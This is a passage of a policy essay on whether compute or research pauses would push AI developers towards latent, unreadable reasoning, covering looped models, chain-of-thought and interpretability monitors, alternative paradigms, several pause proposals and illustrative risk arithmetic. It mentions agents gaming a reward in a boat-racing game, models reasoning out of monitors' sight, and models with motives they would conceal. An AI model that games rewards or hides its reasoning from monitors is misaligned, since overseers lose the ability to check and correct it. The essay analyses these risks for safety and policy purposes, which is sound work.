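Astra's design is the other possible example of AI becoming less legible without a pause. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes its looped layers mainly as a way to save money at a time when business customers were complaining about the cost of AI. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing. The SMELT study found a saving of only 6.8–18% in training compute, so the size of the saving probably depends on what the researchers held equal. Companies also have a commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning, because competitors find it harder to copy the model by training on its output when some of the reasoning is missing.

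OpenAI doesn't accept that the design is to blame. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that the company says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that nobody there intended this. Raschka points out that looping does not in itself suppress written reasoning. Looping may let a model reason with fewer written steps, but making the model larger does too.

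Either explanation counts against the third premise. If general capability is responsible, scaling is making models less legible, so a cap on pretraining would slow one of the causes. If looping is responsible, a leading company adopted a less legible design while it was free to scale.

A pause could still make things worse by strengthening the cost motive. Under a total compute cap, companies couldn't buy more chips to serve their customers, so a design that used less computing per request would be worth more to them. A run cap wouldn't limit those chips, so it would add much less to the existing incentive.

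### Reading a model's internals instead

A decline in written reasoning would matter less if overseers had another way to read models. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the team expects to learn less from observing its models from the outside.

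A complete account of a model's internal activity has proved difficult to produce, but translating that activity into text is turning out to be easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though Lindsey's team does not yet think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said in September that chain-of-thought monitoring currently had no good substitute.

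In Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, one copy of Claude describes an internal vector in words, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the more information the description must contain. A close match doesn't guarantee that people will understand the description correctly, because the second copy might rely on odd phrasing that means nothing to a human reader.

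Looped models may suit this approach fairly well. A model trained to work with a varying number of loops has to be ready to produce a word after any of them. Researchers report that in small models of this kind, they can decode the state after each loop into a plausible word. A series of single words is still much less informative than a paragraph of reasoning.

The translation methods also rely on the model's own ability to use language. A model that learned from human text and then began to reason in vectors might still be able to put those vectors into words. But an agent that learned everything by trial and error would have no words for its concepts, so researchers would have to build a translator from scratch. Progress on these methods is therefore more reassuring about latent reasoning in language models than about the brain-like AI that worries Byrnes.

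### Money and people in other paradigms

Investors are already funding alternatives to language models. Except for Safe Superintelligence's figure, which is older, the figures in this table come from *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer.

| Company | Leading figure | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | World models that predict abstract states | Over $1 billion |
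| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly head of reinforcement learning at DeepMind | Reinforcement learning from experience | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion, at a reported valuation of $5 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million, at a valuation of $1.45 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI | Undisclosed | About $3 billion by April 2025 |
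| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

Silver wants to build systems that learn from experience and play instead of imitating human data. AlphaZero, which he worked on at DeepMind, became superhuman at chess this way. Like Byrnes's brain-like AI, such a system wouldn't have to reason in text, and its motives would come from its reward. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who used to work at DeepMind, thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" when companies commercialised language models first.

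LeCun's design compresses what it observes into an abstract state, discarding details such as individual pixels, and predicts how that state will change. Another part of the system would act and learn from the consequences. The system could compare plans by predicting their results, and none of this would have to be expressed in words. An early version at Meta let a robot move objects it hadn't seen before.

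World Labs and Odyssey also build world models, but theirs mostly generate video or interactive scenes. A person can look at a generated scene, and the model that makes it isn't pursuing a goal. Counting all the money for "world models" as investment in illegible agents would therefore overstate the shift.

Symbolic approaches might even be more legible than language models. People could understand how the rule-based systems of 50 years ago reached their decisions, and Cao wants AI to work with an explicit, changing graph of concepts. But Unreasonable Labs has raised less than a seventieth as much as either AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence.

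The amounts in the table total more than $6 billion, which partly rebuts antra's claim that hardly anyone is trying new designs on a commercial scale. Antra thought a serious attempt would take billions of dollars, and a few companies now have at least one billion each. The total is still very small compared with the hundreds of billions a year that the largest technology companies spend, mostly on data centres. If a pause led investors to move even a few percent of that spending to new designs, it could multiply the budget for them.

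The leading companies are also working on other approaches. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft work on world models. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

None of this means a paradigm change is close. Cameron says current world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. They need first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much scarcer than text, so startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Language models might reach whatever counts as general intelligence before any of these companies has a competitive system.

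### How quickly a new paradigm could catch up

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the view that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He estimates when new paradigms will arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. Modern deep learning was 16 years old, which suggests another 16 years for an advance as big as deep learning.

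Alexander also gives a 25% chance of the first within three years and of the second within five. He doesn't write out a formula, but these figures fit a common version of the rule:

chance within *t* years = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

Here *a* is the age of the current paradigm in years. If *a* is 9 and *t* is 3, the chance is 3/12, or 25%. Over a ten-year pause, it would be 10/19, or 53%, even if the pause had no effect on research.

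The rule is a crude starting point. It uses one number, and its answer depends on which advance you count from. If you count from the reasoning models of 2024, which are on Alexander's own list of landmarks, the rule would give a 50% chance of another advance of that size within two years. Alexander thinks that growing numbers of researchers and contributions from AI will make progress faster than the rule suggests.

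His next point matters more for compute limits. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and most of that time went into scaling up. The data centres now exist, so any leading company willing to bet on a new paradigm could apply enormous amounts of compute to it almost at once.

Suppose researchers show that a new method works at 10²¹ FLOP. If the largest affordable run grew 4x a year from there, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take a little over eight years. A company that already owned the chips could do a run of that size within months, leaving people far less time to learn how to oversee the new kind of system before it became powerful.

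This counts against leaving scale unrestricted, because each year of growth adds to the compute available to the next paradigm. A run cap would apply to that paradigm too, if it covered all kinds of training, and a total compute cap would keep the stock of chips from growing. Neither would help much if Byrnes is right that the next paradigm needs hardly any compute, although the number of chips would still determine how many copies people could run.

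Another part of the essay supports opponents of a pause. Alexander thinks that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling works, but that if it stopped working, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had. If he is right, a cap would start that search early by legally preventing companies from scaling. The hiring of Shazeer and the work on world models suggest that companies are already searching to some extent, but they may be searching much less than they would if they had no other way to improve their models.

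### Incentives to move to latent reasoning

Latent reasoning would be a smaller step than any of these paradigms because developers could start from an existing language model. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 essay from the research group Aether, lists six reasons to expect a shift to latent reasoning and seven to doubt it.

Much of the case for having models reason in vectors instead of text is that a token carries little information. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold about 131,000 bits, or nearly 8,000 times as much. A lot of that may be useless for the next step, and having to summarise may even help the model. Still, it would be surprising if words that people developed for speaking to each other were the best medium for a machine's reasoning. A model with both options could write whenever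 that worked better, so in principle it would never do worse than a model that could only write.

The arguments for staying with text are more practical. Pretraining on human writing gives a model a great deal of practice at reasoning in words, and there is no comparable collection of useful vectors to train on. Models also have to produce essays, emails and code, which limits the benefit of thinking in a very different form. Reasoning in words may also reduce errors, because choosing a word discards small deviations that could grow with each step if the model reasoned in vectors.

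Time is another obstacle. Training runs rarely last more than about six months, because developers want to use the latest chips and methods. If hidden steps made every batch of text take four times as long to process, the model would get through only a quarter as many batches in that time. Developers can make the batches larger, but beyond a certain size this helps very little.

Readable reasoning is also useful commercially. Developers and customers read it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and developers use it to detect misuse and to train other models. One reader of the essay suggests that readable reasoning could also make models more capable. A developer could insert a remark such as "I made a mistake here" into a chain of thought, let the model continue, and train it on the revised reasoning if the answer improved.

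Safety is probably the weakest of these incentives. According to the essay, companies probably would not accept a large disadvantage for long to keep reasoning visible. Another reader expects that if one company made latent reasoning work much better than text, all the others would follow as soon as they had dealt with the immediate side effects.

A compute limit could change the practical arguments, depending on what it counts. Latent reasoning is expensive to train because it leaves chips idle, but a limit in FLOP counts only the operations that chips perform, so idle time wouldn't count towards it. Suppose a company owns enough chips to do 10²⁷ FLOP in six months, and the law caps each run at 10²⁶. It could train a latent reasoner at a tenth of the usual efficiency and still finish within six months. A shortage of chips would instead discourage latent reasoning, because companies would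 want to keep the chips they had in use. This is a reason to think a run cap could encourage latent reasoning more than export controls have.

As far as outsiders know, no leading lab has released a model that does long stretches of its reasoning in vectors. Astra comes closest, but how close depends on the definition. For a prediction market, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger set the threshold at 100,000 major operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without any readable text in between. The Aether essay's preferred threshold is 10,000. Qwen3-235B, a deep open model from 2025, does about 470 such operations in one pass (five in each of its 94 layers), so it would need about 21 passes to reach 10,000 and 213 to reach 100,000. These counts are much coarser than those used for opaque serial depth.

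OpenAI hasn't published the number for Astra. If GPT-4 does about 500 such operations, a model within a factor of two of it does at most about 1,000, well below either line. But several experts told Kahn they were worried about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further.

Published research is mixed on how far developers could take looping. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped model from 2025, averaged 32 loops in training. Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two. Larger looped models have used fewer loops so far, which may mean that many loops aren't worth the extra compute at scale.

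### Forecasts and company commitments

When the Aether essay appeared, Roger's market gave a 47% chance that the first transformative AIs would reason mainly in text. Another market gave a 91% chance that transformers would still be the best design for language modelling by 2026. The essay is slightly more optimistic than both markets about staying with transformers. The second forecast is limited evidence about legibility, because a looped transformer is still a transformer. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a leading company adopts latent reasoning in March 2027.

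The 47% figure leaves a 53% chance that the first transformative AIs will not rely mainly on text, so a pause could raise that chance by at most about 47 percentage points. This limit is approximate because the market's question did not assume there would be no pause, and the market dates from before Astra. The limit also doesn't measure how much sooner a pause might bring a shift away from text.

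Companies have made some promises about readable reasoning, but they are fairly loose:

- In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from several leading companies, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. This was a recommendation from individuals and did not bind their employers.
- In March 2026, OpenAI undertook to report in its model documentation how well each model can control its reasoning, and to avoid training that directly rewards or penalises the chain of thought.
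- In September 2026, Astra's model card stated that OpenAI would not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it had new ways to demonstrate alignment. It didn't specify the limit.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers turns reports on monitorability into a formal filing with the EU's AI Office. Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications, partly because other companies might go further even if OpenAI holds back.

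OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet the model became much harder to monitor. If OpenAI is right, companies could keep every specific promise they have made about training and still lose readable reasoning. A promise to keep monitorability above a stated level would cover losses from any cause, but no leading company is known to have made one with a numerical threshold.

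## How pause proposals differ in the research they leave free

The word "pause" covers plans that would send researchers in nearly opposite directions. Some would restrict chips but not algorithms, while the most detailed published plan would do almost the reverse. Whether a pause pushes developers towards less legible AI depends a good deal on which ways of improving a model it still allows.

Five recent proposals cover most of the range. *AI 2040: Plan A* comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, replied with an alternative, and Oliver Habryka has suggested a variant. The other two are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty and the limits on perplexity that OpenAI has floated.

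| Proposal | Main restriction | What developers could still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | New algorithms, and a ceiling on capability | Mostly the size of training runs |
| Davidson's alternative | New chips and chip factories | Algorithms, at a controlled pace |
| Habryka's variant | The supply of compute | Algorithms, as far as scarce compute allows |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Uses of existing AI |
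| Perplexity limits | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | Everything that comes after pretraining |

### Plan A: more compute, slower algorithms

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation written as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, explains the main steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. They then jointly raise a limit on AI capability, stopping for some years at about the level of the most brilliant people.

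Under Plan A, compute keeps growing throughout. Regulators try to get most improvement from bigger training runs, because chips are hard to hide and algorithms are easy to copy. A secret project with 1% of the world's chips could use every new algorithm that leaked, but it would gain nothing from somebody else's new data centre. For the same reason, Plan A favours software progress that doesn't spread easily, such as methods that work only at large scale, software designed around particular chips, and huge collections of reinforcement learning tasks.

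Plan A is mostly good for legibility. Developers could reach each new ceiling by enlarging the kind of model they already have, and Alexander argues that with the race over they would have no reason to rush towards unreadable chains of thought. But larger models also get better at reasoning without writing it down. The collections of reinforcement learning tasks are another concern. If van der Weij and colleagues are right that varied training favours general strategies such as reward-seeking, Plan A would encourage reward-seeking, which is one of the reasons readable reasoning is needed.

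The plan also makes research public. Roughly anything an AI researcher sees, including training code and network designs, would be visible to everyone, and governments could agree to ban methods they disliked. Companies couldn't keep discoveries secret, so they would have less reason to look for a new paradigm. Critics reply that being first would still be an advantage. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement says that Romeo Dean, who worked on the plan, has accepted on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

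Another commenter thinks that regulating algorithms would slow progress by a factor of two at most, and has much more faith in governments' ability to control chips and the machines that make them. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use, and the Indian regulator approves it. Academics start to suspect that the dataset has also made the model smarter. The American agency that should investigate has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time the agency has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method.

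A factor of two would not be enough for Plan A. In its first three years the world's compute grows about fivefold a year. The formula from the earlier worked example, with algorithms that would otherwise improve 6x a year, gives the time to a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute:

| Compute | Algorithms | Years to 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 5x a year | As before | 2.0 |
| Grows 5x a year | Rate halved | 2.8 |
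| Grows 5x a year | Stopped | 4.3 |
| Frozen | As before | 3.9 |
| Frozen | Rate halved | 7.7 |

Halving the rate of algorithmic progress adds less than a year of delay if compute is growing this fast, and nearly four years if compute is frozen. These calculations leave out Plan A's ceiling on capability, which would stop developers whatever inputs they had. If regulators can't control algorithms, Plan A depends almost entirely on that ceiling and on how well they can measure capability. In a follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project asks how much limits on large experiments would slow software progress, and says a limit on total compute may be needed if the effect is small.

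### Davidson's "dry tinder"

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Davidson compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with wooden scaffolding. The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and make progress very fast, and the scaffolding is compute. Plan A multiplies the world's stock of compute by about 100 by 2033, and by another 100 by 2040. If the deal collapsed, whoever broke it could use all those chips for AI research.

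Davidson uses an estimate from Plan A's own team that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would then make it 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033. A 10,000-fold increase would make it about 600 times as fast, so in 2040 it would take less than a day. The 2040 figure is hard to believe, since some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available, but a much smaller speedup would still leave people very little time to react. Banned algorithms add to the danger, because companies can keep inventing them as long as they publish them, and someone who broke the deal could use all of them at once.

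Plan A proposes to deter cheating through what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and its chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. Davidson doubts that either side could detect cheating within days, but is more worried about whether it would act. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would persuade China not to destroy American data centres even if the United States cheated, because China would lose its own. By the 2030s the targets would also have to include chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

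The alternative is to ban new chips and chip factories and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. Davidson leans towards software, but he accepts the second premise, which is a serious drawback of this approach. He thinks growth through compute is probably safer because developers can run very large models with legible chains of thought instead of smaller ones that use neuralese.

This may concede more than necessary. In OpenAI's tests, a small model that reasons at length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, so software can improve without neuralese. Improving software would still lead developers to search more widely, and somebody would have to stop them from using what they found.

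Davidson's case for starting with software is about keeping options open:

1. People will have to work out how to align neuralese-style systems eventually, because otherwise they remain a permanent temptation.
2. They could do this by scaling compute, handing over to a very capable and readable AI, and letting it develop neuralese. Or they could start with the readable AI they already have, which is less capable, and develop neuralese with its help.
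3. Which is safer depends on things nobody knows yet, such as whether governments can detect cheating quickly, whether they can eliminate secret projects, and whether anyone can develop software that secret projects couldn't use.
4. The world will learn more about these as time passes, so it should begin with whichever approach is easier to abandon.
5. Countries that began with software could switch by building more chips, though it would take a while. Countries that began with chips would have to destroy data centres and factories worth a fortune, and probably wouldn't.
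6. So they should begin with software.

The fifth step is the weak one, because chips can be given up, though with difficulty, and algorithms can't. If researchers discovered under the software plan that neuralese worked very well and was very hard to align, governments could build more data centres, but nobody could undo the discovery. Plan A slows algorithmic progress for this reason. Forethought's essay acknowledges that software is more likely to leak, and suggests better security and algorithms that need enormous training runs. But it treats leaks as a separate drawback and leaves them out when comparing which plan is easier to reverse.

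One commenter on Plan A believes that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a government that wanted to shrink its stockpile could stop making new chips and wait. This would be politically easier than bombing, but far too slow once a deal had collapsed. The option-value argument still has some force, but the two sides are more evenly balanced than the six steps make them seem, and Davidson is unsure which plan is safer overall.

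### Limiting chips and leaving algorithms free

Habryka's variant keeps much of Plan A but relies mainly on limiting compute. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly because chips would be scarce. He thinks that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. The AI Futures Project agrees that a version of its plan based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

Its estimates give some idea of how severe the shortage would have to be. The project's best guess is now that an intelligence explosion would go 6 times slower with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the explosion would otherwise take a year, stretching it to 15 years would mean leaving developers with about 32 times less compute than they would have had, and stretching it to 30 years would mean about 79 times less. These numbers are only a rough guide,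 because they extend the estimate well past the tenfold cut it was made for. But they suggest that Habryka's figure would require deep cuts relative to what companies plan to build, and that freezing the world's stock of chips for a year or two would fall far short.

The variant could either increase or reduce legibility. Scarce chips would discourage latent reasoning, which leaves chips idle during training, but would also discourage long written reasoning, which uses a lot of chips. Unlike a simple cap, the variant keeps other parts of Plan A. If those included public research, regulators could see a company switching to an unreadable design and forbid it. They would need to forbid only a few dangerous designs, which is less work than deciding which of thousands of small improvements to allow.

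A more drastic version would dismantle the chip industry. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests destroying many of the existing chips, the factories, the lithography machines inside them and the equipment that makes those machines, and dispersing the engineers. If the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, and could use that time to negotiate another.

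In a reply, a Plan A co-author writes that a secret project with 100,000 chips would hardly matter under Plan A, because everyone else would have so many more. In a world that had given up advanced chips, the same project might be the most powerful AI project anywhere. By 2040 it could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient, with nobody outside able to see what sort of AI it was building. The co-author thinks there is a more than 70% chance that spies would find the project before it got that far.

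The idea of pausing only part of AI development is older than these plans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, discussed it in *We're Not Ready* (2023). His ideal was a worldwide pause on more capable models, on the hardware for large training runs, and on algorithmic innovations that could contribute to them. He was less certain about partial pauses. The argument for leaving algorithms out of a pause is that governments could start sooner, with a rule they know how to check, and that some delay is better than none while they work on the rest. The argument against it concerns how algorithms might develop in the meantime.

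### Restricting research as well

MIRI's draft treaty, from November 2025, would close the gap that Karnofsky was worried about. Scher and colleagues set two thresholds:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training runs are forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and the treaty's authorities monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers don't need permission.

The upper limit on training compute is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1 and a fifth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms would make models trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty took effect. Countries could lower the limit later. People could keep using existing AI, on chips that inspectors had located, gathered into monitored sites and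 checked for forbidden training.

The thresholds alone would leave researchers a lot of room to try new designs. Meta's researchers tried latent reasoning on GPT-2, which is small enough to fall below the lower threshold. The looped model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula, even before counting the loops. Its developers would therefore have needed approval, which a regulator could have refused. But researchers could have worked out the basic idea on a smaller model without approval.

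The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can't detect an idea by looking at chips, so they would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues describe these restrictions as narrowly targeted, and admit that new development methods could make the whole agreement less effective.

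This is the only plan compared here that also tries to stop the search for substitutes for scaling. If it worked, the first premise would mostly fail, because researchers who couldn't scale up wouldn't be free to look for another paradigm either. If it only partly worked, honest researchers would stop while others continued in secret.

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, would go further still. In a comment quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks its best feature is that it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut everything down. Plan A's team calls a full shutdown "Plan S" and takes it seriously, but thinks such a deal would be unstable and have little support.

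One commenter on Plan A proposes legal penalties for sharing new AI knowledge and a ban on founding AI labs. The precedents are American laws that have kept some research on radar and nuclear weapons secret for decades. The commenter argues that AI advanced quickly because companies gave their ideas away, as Google did with the transformer, and that a more efficient kind of AI would be dangerous in anybody's hands.

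The AI Futures Project replies that, besides the usual reasons for not restricting speech, such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI and the companies' safety claims. It doesn't rule the idea out if there is enough political support and a way to limit the damage. A second difficulty is that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's labs but nobody published anything, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm the labs found, and each could run it secretly.

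Secrecy would also make it easier to adopt an illegible design without anyone noticing. Outsiders can see little even now, as an essay by a member of METR's staff on the blog Planned Obsolescence shows. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to send companies written questions and justify in advance how each related to misalignment. It could ask whether any models reasoned in neuralese, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered that they had no such architecture. But it couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail, which might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them.

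If all research were public, researchers at rival companies could spot an unreadable design, or a training method that damages the chain of thought, and object as soon as it appeared. The essay admits that this is a lot to demand, since companies would lose most of the value of their methods and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

Any pause plan has to choose between the risk that open research will spread algorithms and the risk that secret research will hide them. Someone who mainly fears, as Byrnes does, that a new paradigm needing little compute will reach thousands of groups has reason to prefer secrecy. Openness makes more sense if the likelier danger is a big company quietly switching from AI that reasons in text to AI that reasons in vectors, and so far there is more evidence for that danger.

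### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would limit results rather than inputs. In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Pachocki had already suggested perplexity as a measure.

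To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model some text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity over the two is 4, the same as for an even choice among four options. The pretraining loss is the average negative log probability of the tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss, so a limit on one also limits the other.

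A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz is unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI but considers it much better than compute alone, because a compute limit doesn't account for gains in efficiency. A perplexity limit would also hold back reasoning that models don't write out.

Its main weakness, as Kaplan pointed out, is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, for example, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Once a developer reached the limit, further gains would have to come from later stages of training, so the developer would spend its money there. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous than letting pretraining improve.

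This is the same worry as the second premise, with reinforcement learning as the substitute. Experiments so far suggest that a shift to reinforcement learning would affect models' motives more reliably than the readability of their text. A perplexity limit might therefore produce models that still have to write out their reasoning but are more likely to have motives they would conceal. Whether that would be a good trade depends on whether developers avoid optimizing the written reasoning during training.

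Kaplan also points out that developers could change the measured loss without changing much else, for example by altering the mix of training data or the format of the test. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves. A limit that applied to every company would therefore require a common test.

There is some evidence on how much progress the later stages of training would still allow. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among open reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies are similar, a year's worth of progress would take about 1.9 years under a perplexity limit (range 1.3 to 2.9).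 Ivanov treats this as an upper bound on the slowdown, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else and might also do better at it than the developers of open models.

A limit of this kind would not restrict an agent that learned everything by trial and error, because such an agent doesn't predict text and so has no meaningful perplexity. But Pachocki adds a condition that most plans lack, which is that companies would promise not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. A company that switched to an unreadable design would make its own milestone harder to reach, and could be held at the limit while its rivals went past it. If the milestones were demanding and outsiders checked them, the rule would directly reward companies for keeping their AI legible.

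Kaplan would add other measures, including overall capability, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how well models can evade monitoring. The last measure comes closer than anything else in these proposals to limiting illegibility itself. It would apply equally to latent reasoning, looped layers, and a larger model that didn't need to write out much of its reasoning.

### Whether the added time is worth the risk

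According to the fourth premise, the loss of legible AI outweighs whatever a pause gains in time. Some invented numbers help to see what this requires. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 15% if AI stays legible and 30% if it doesn't, and that a pause adds a 20% chance of a switch to the less legible kind. The cost is

0.20 × (30% − 15%) = 3 percentage points

With the pause, the total risk is 18%, before counting any benefit from the added time. The pause breaks even if the added time brings the risk back down to 15%, a reduction of about a sixth. The table varies the inputs, all of which are illustrative.

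| Added chance of a switch | Risk if legible | Risk if not | Cost in points | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 30% | 3 | 17% |
| 5% | 15% | 30% | 0.75 | 5% |
| 50% | 15% | 30% | 7.5 | 33% |
| 20% | 15% | 60% | 9 | 38% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 1.6 | 44% |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 2 | 4% |

The last two rows explain much of the disagreement. The 2% and 10% are close to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's more modest estimate for language agents. Anyone who thinks today's AI is that safe has a lot to lose from a switch, so a pause would have to remove nearly half of the remaining risk to be worthwhile. Someone who already puts the risk at 50% would lose little from the switch and would find almost any useful delay worthwhile. Davidson makes the same point about dry tinder, which matters much less to people who expect a disaster anyway.

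The delay needed to break even depends on how much safety research reduces the risk each year. If each extra year of research removed 5% of the remaining risk, the case in the first row would need a delay of about three and a half years. It would need nine years at 2% and a little under two at 10%. In the earlier worked example, freezing compute delayed a dangerous capability by 1.7 years if algorithms kept improving at the same pace, and by 5.5 years if the freeze also halved that pace. At 5% a year, the shorter delay would leave the world slightly worse off, with a risk of about 16.5%, and the longer one would leave it better off, with a risk of about 13.6%. So a pause that covers experiments can be worth the risk of a switch to less legible AI even when a pause that covers only the largest training runs is not.

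These calculations assume that AI would stay legible without a pause, which looks less likely after the models of 2026. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance research would switch to less legible AI without a pause, and that a pause raises it to 60%. The risk then rises from 21% to 24%, still an increase of 3 points, but the added time has to remove only an eighth of the total risk to offset that. A pause on pretraining might also make language models safer by keeping them dependent on written reasoning for longer. If that lowered their risk from 15% to 13%, the increase in the first row would fall from 3 points to 1.4.

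The same arithmetic applies to Plan A, with the deal's collapse in place of the switch. If a collapse after years of stockpiling would also raise the risk from 15% to 30%, a 20% chance of collapse adds the same 3 points. On these figures, scaling compute is the better choice only if the deal is less likely to collapse than software scaling is to produce an illegible paradigm. Both probabilities are hard to estimate, though arms control offers a few precedents for the deal's collapse. As Alexander notes, American and Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted for decades before they lapsed in 2026, while the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years.
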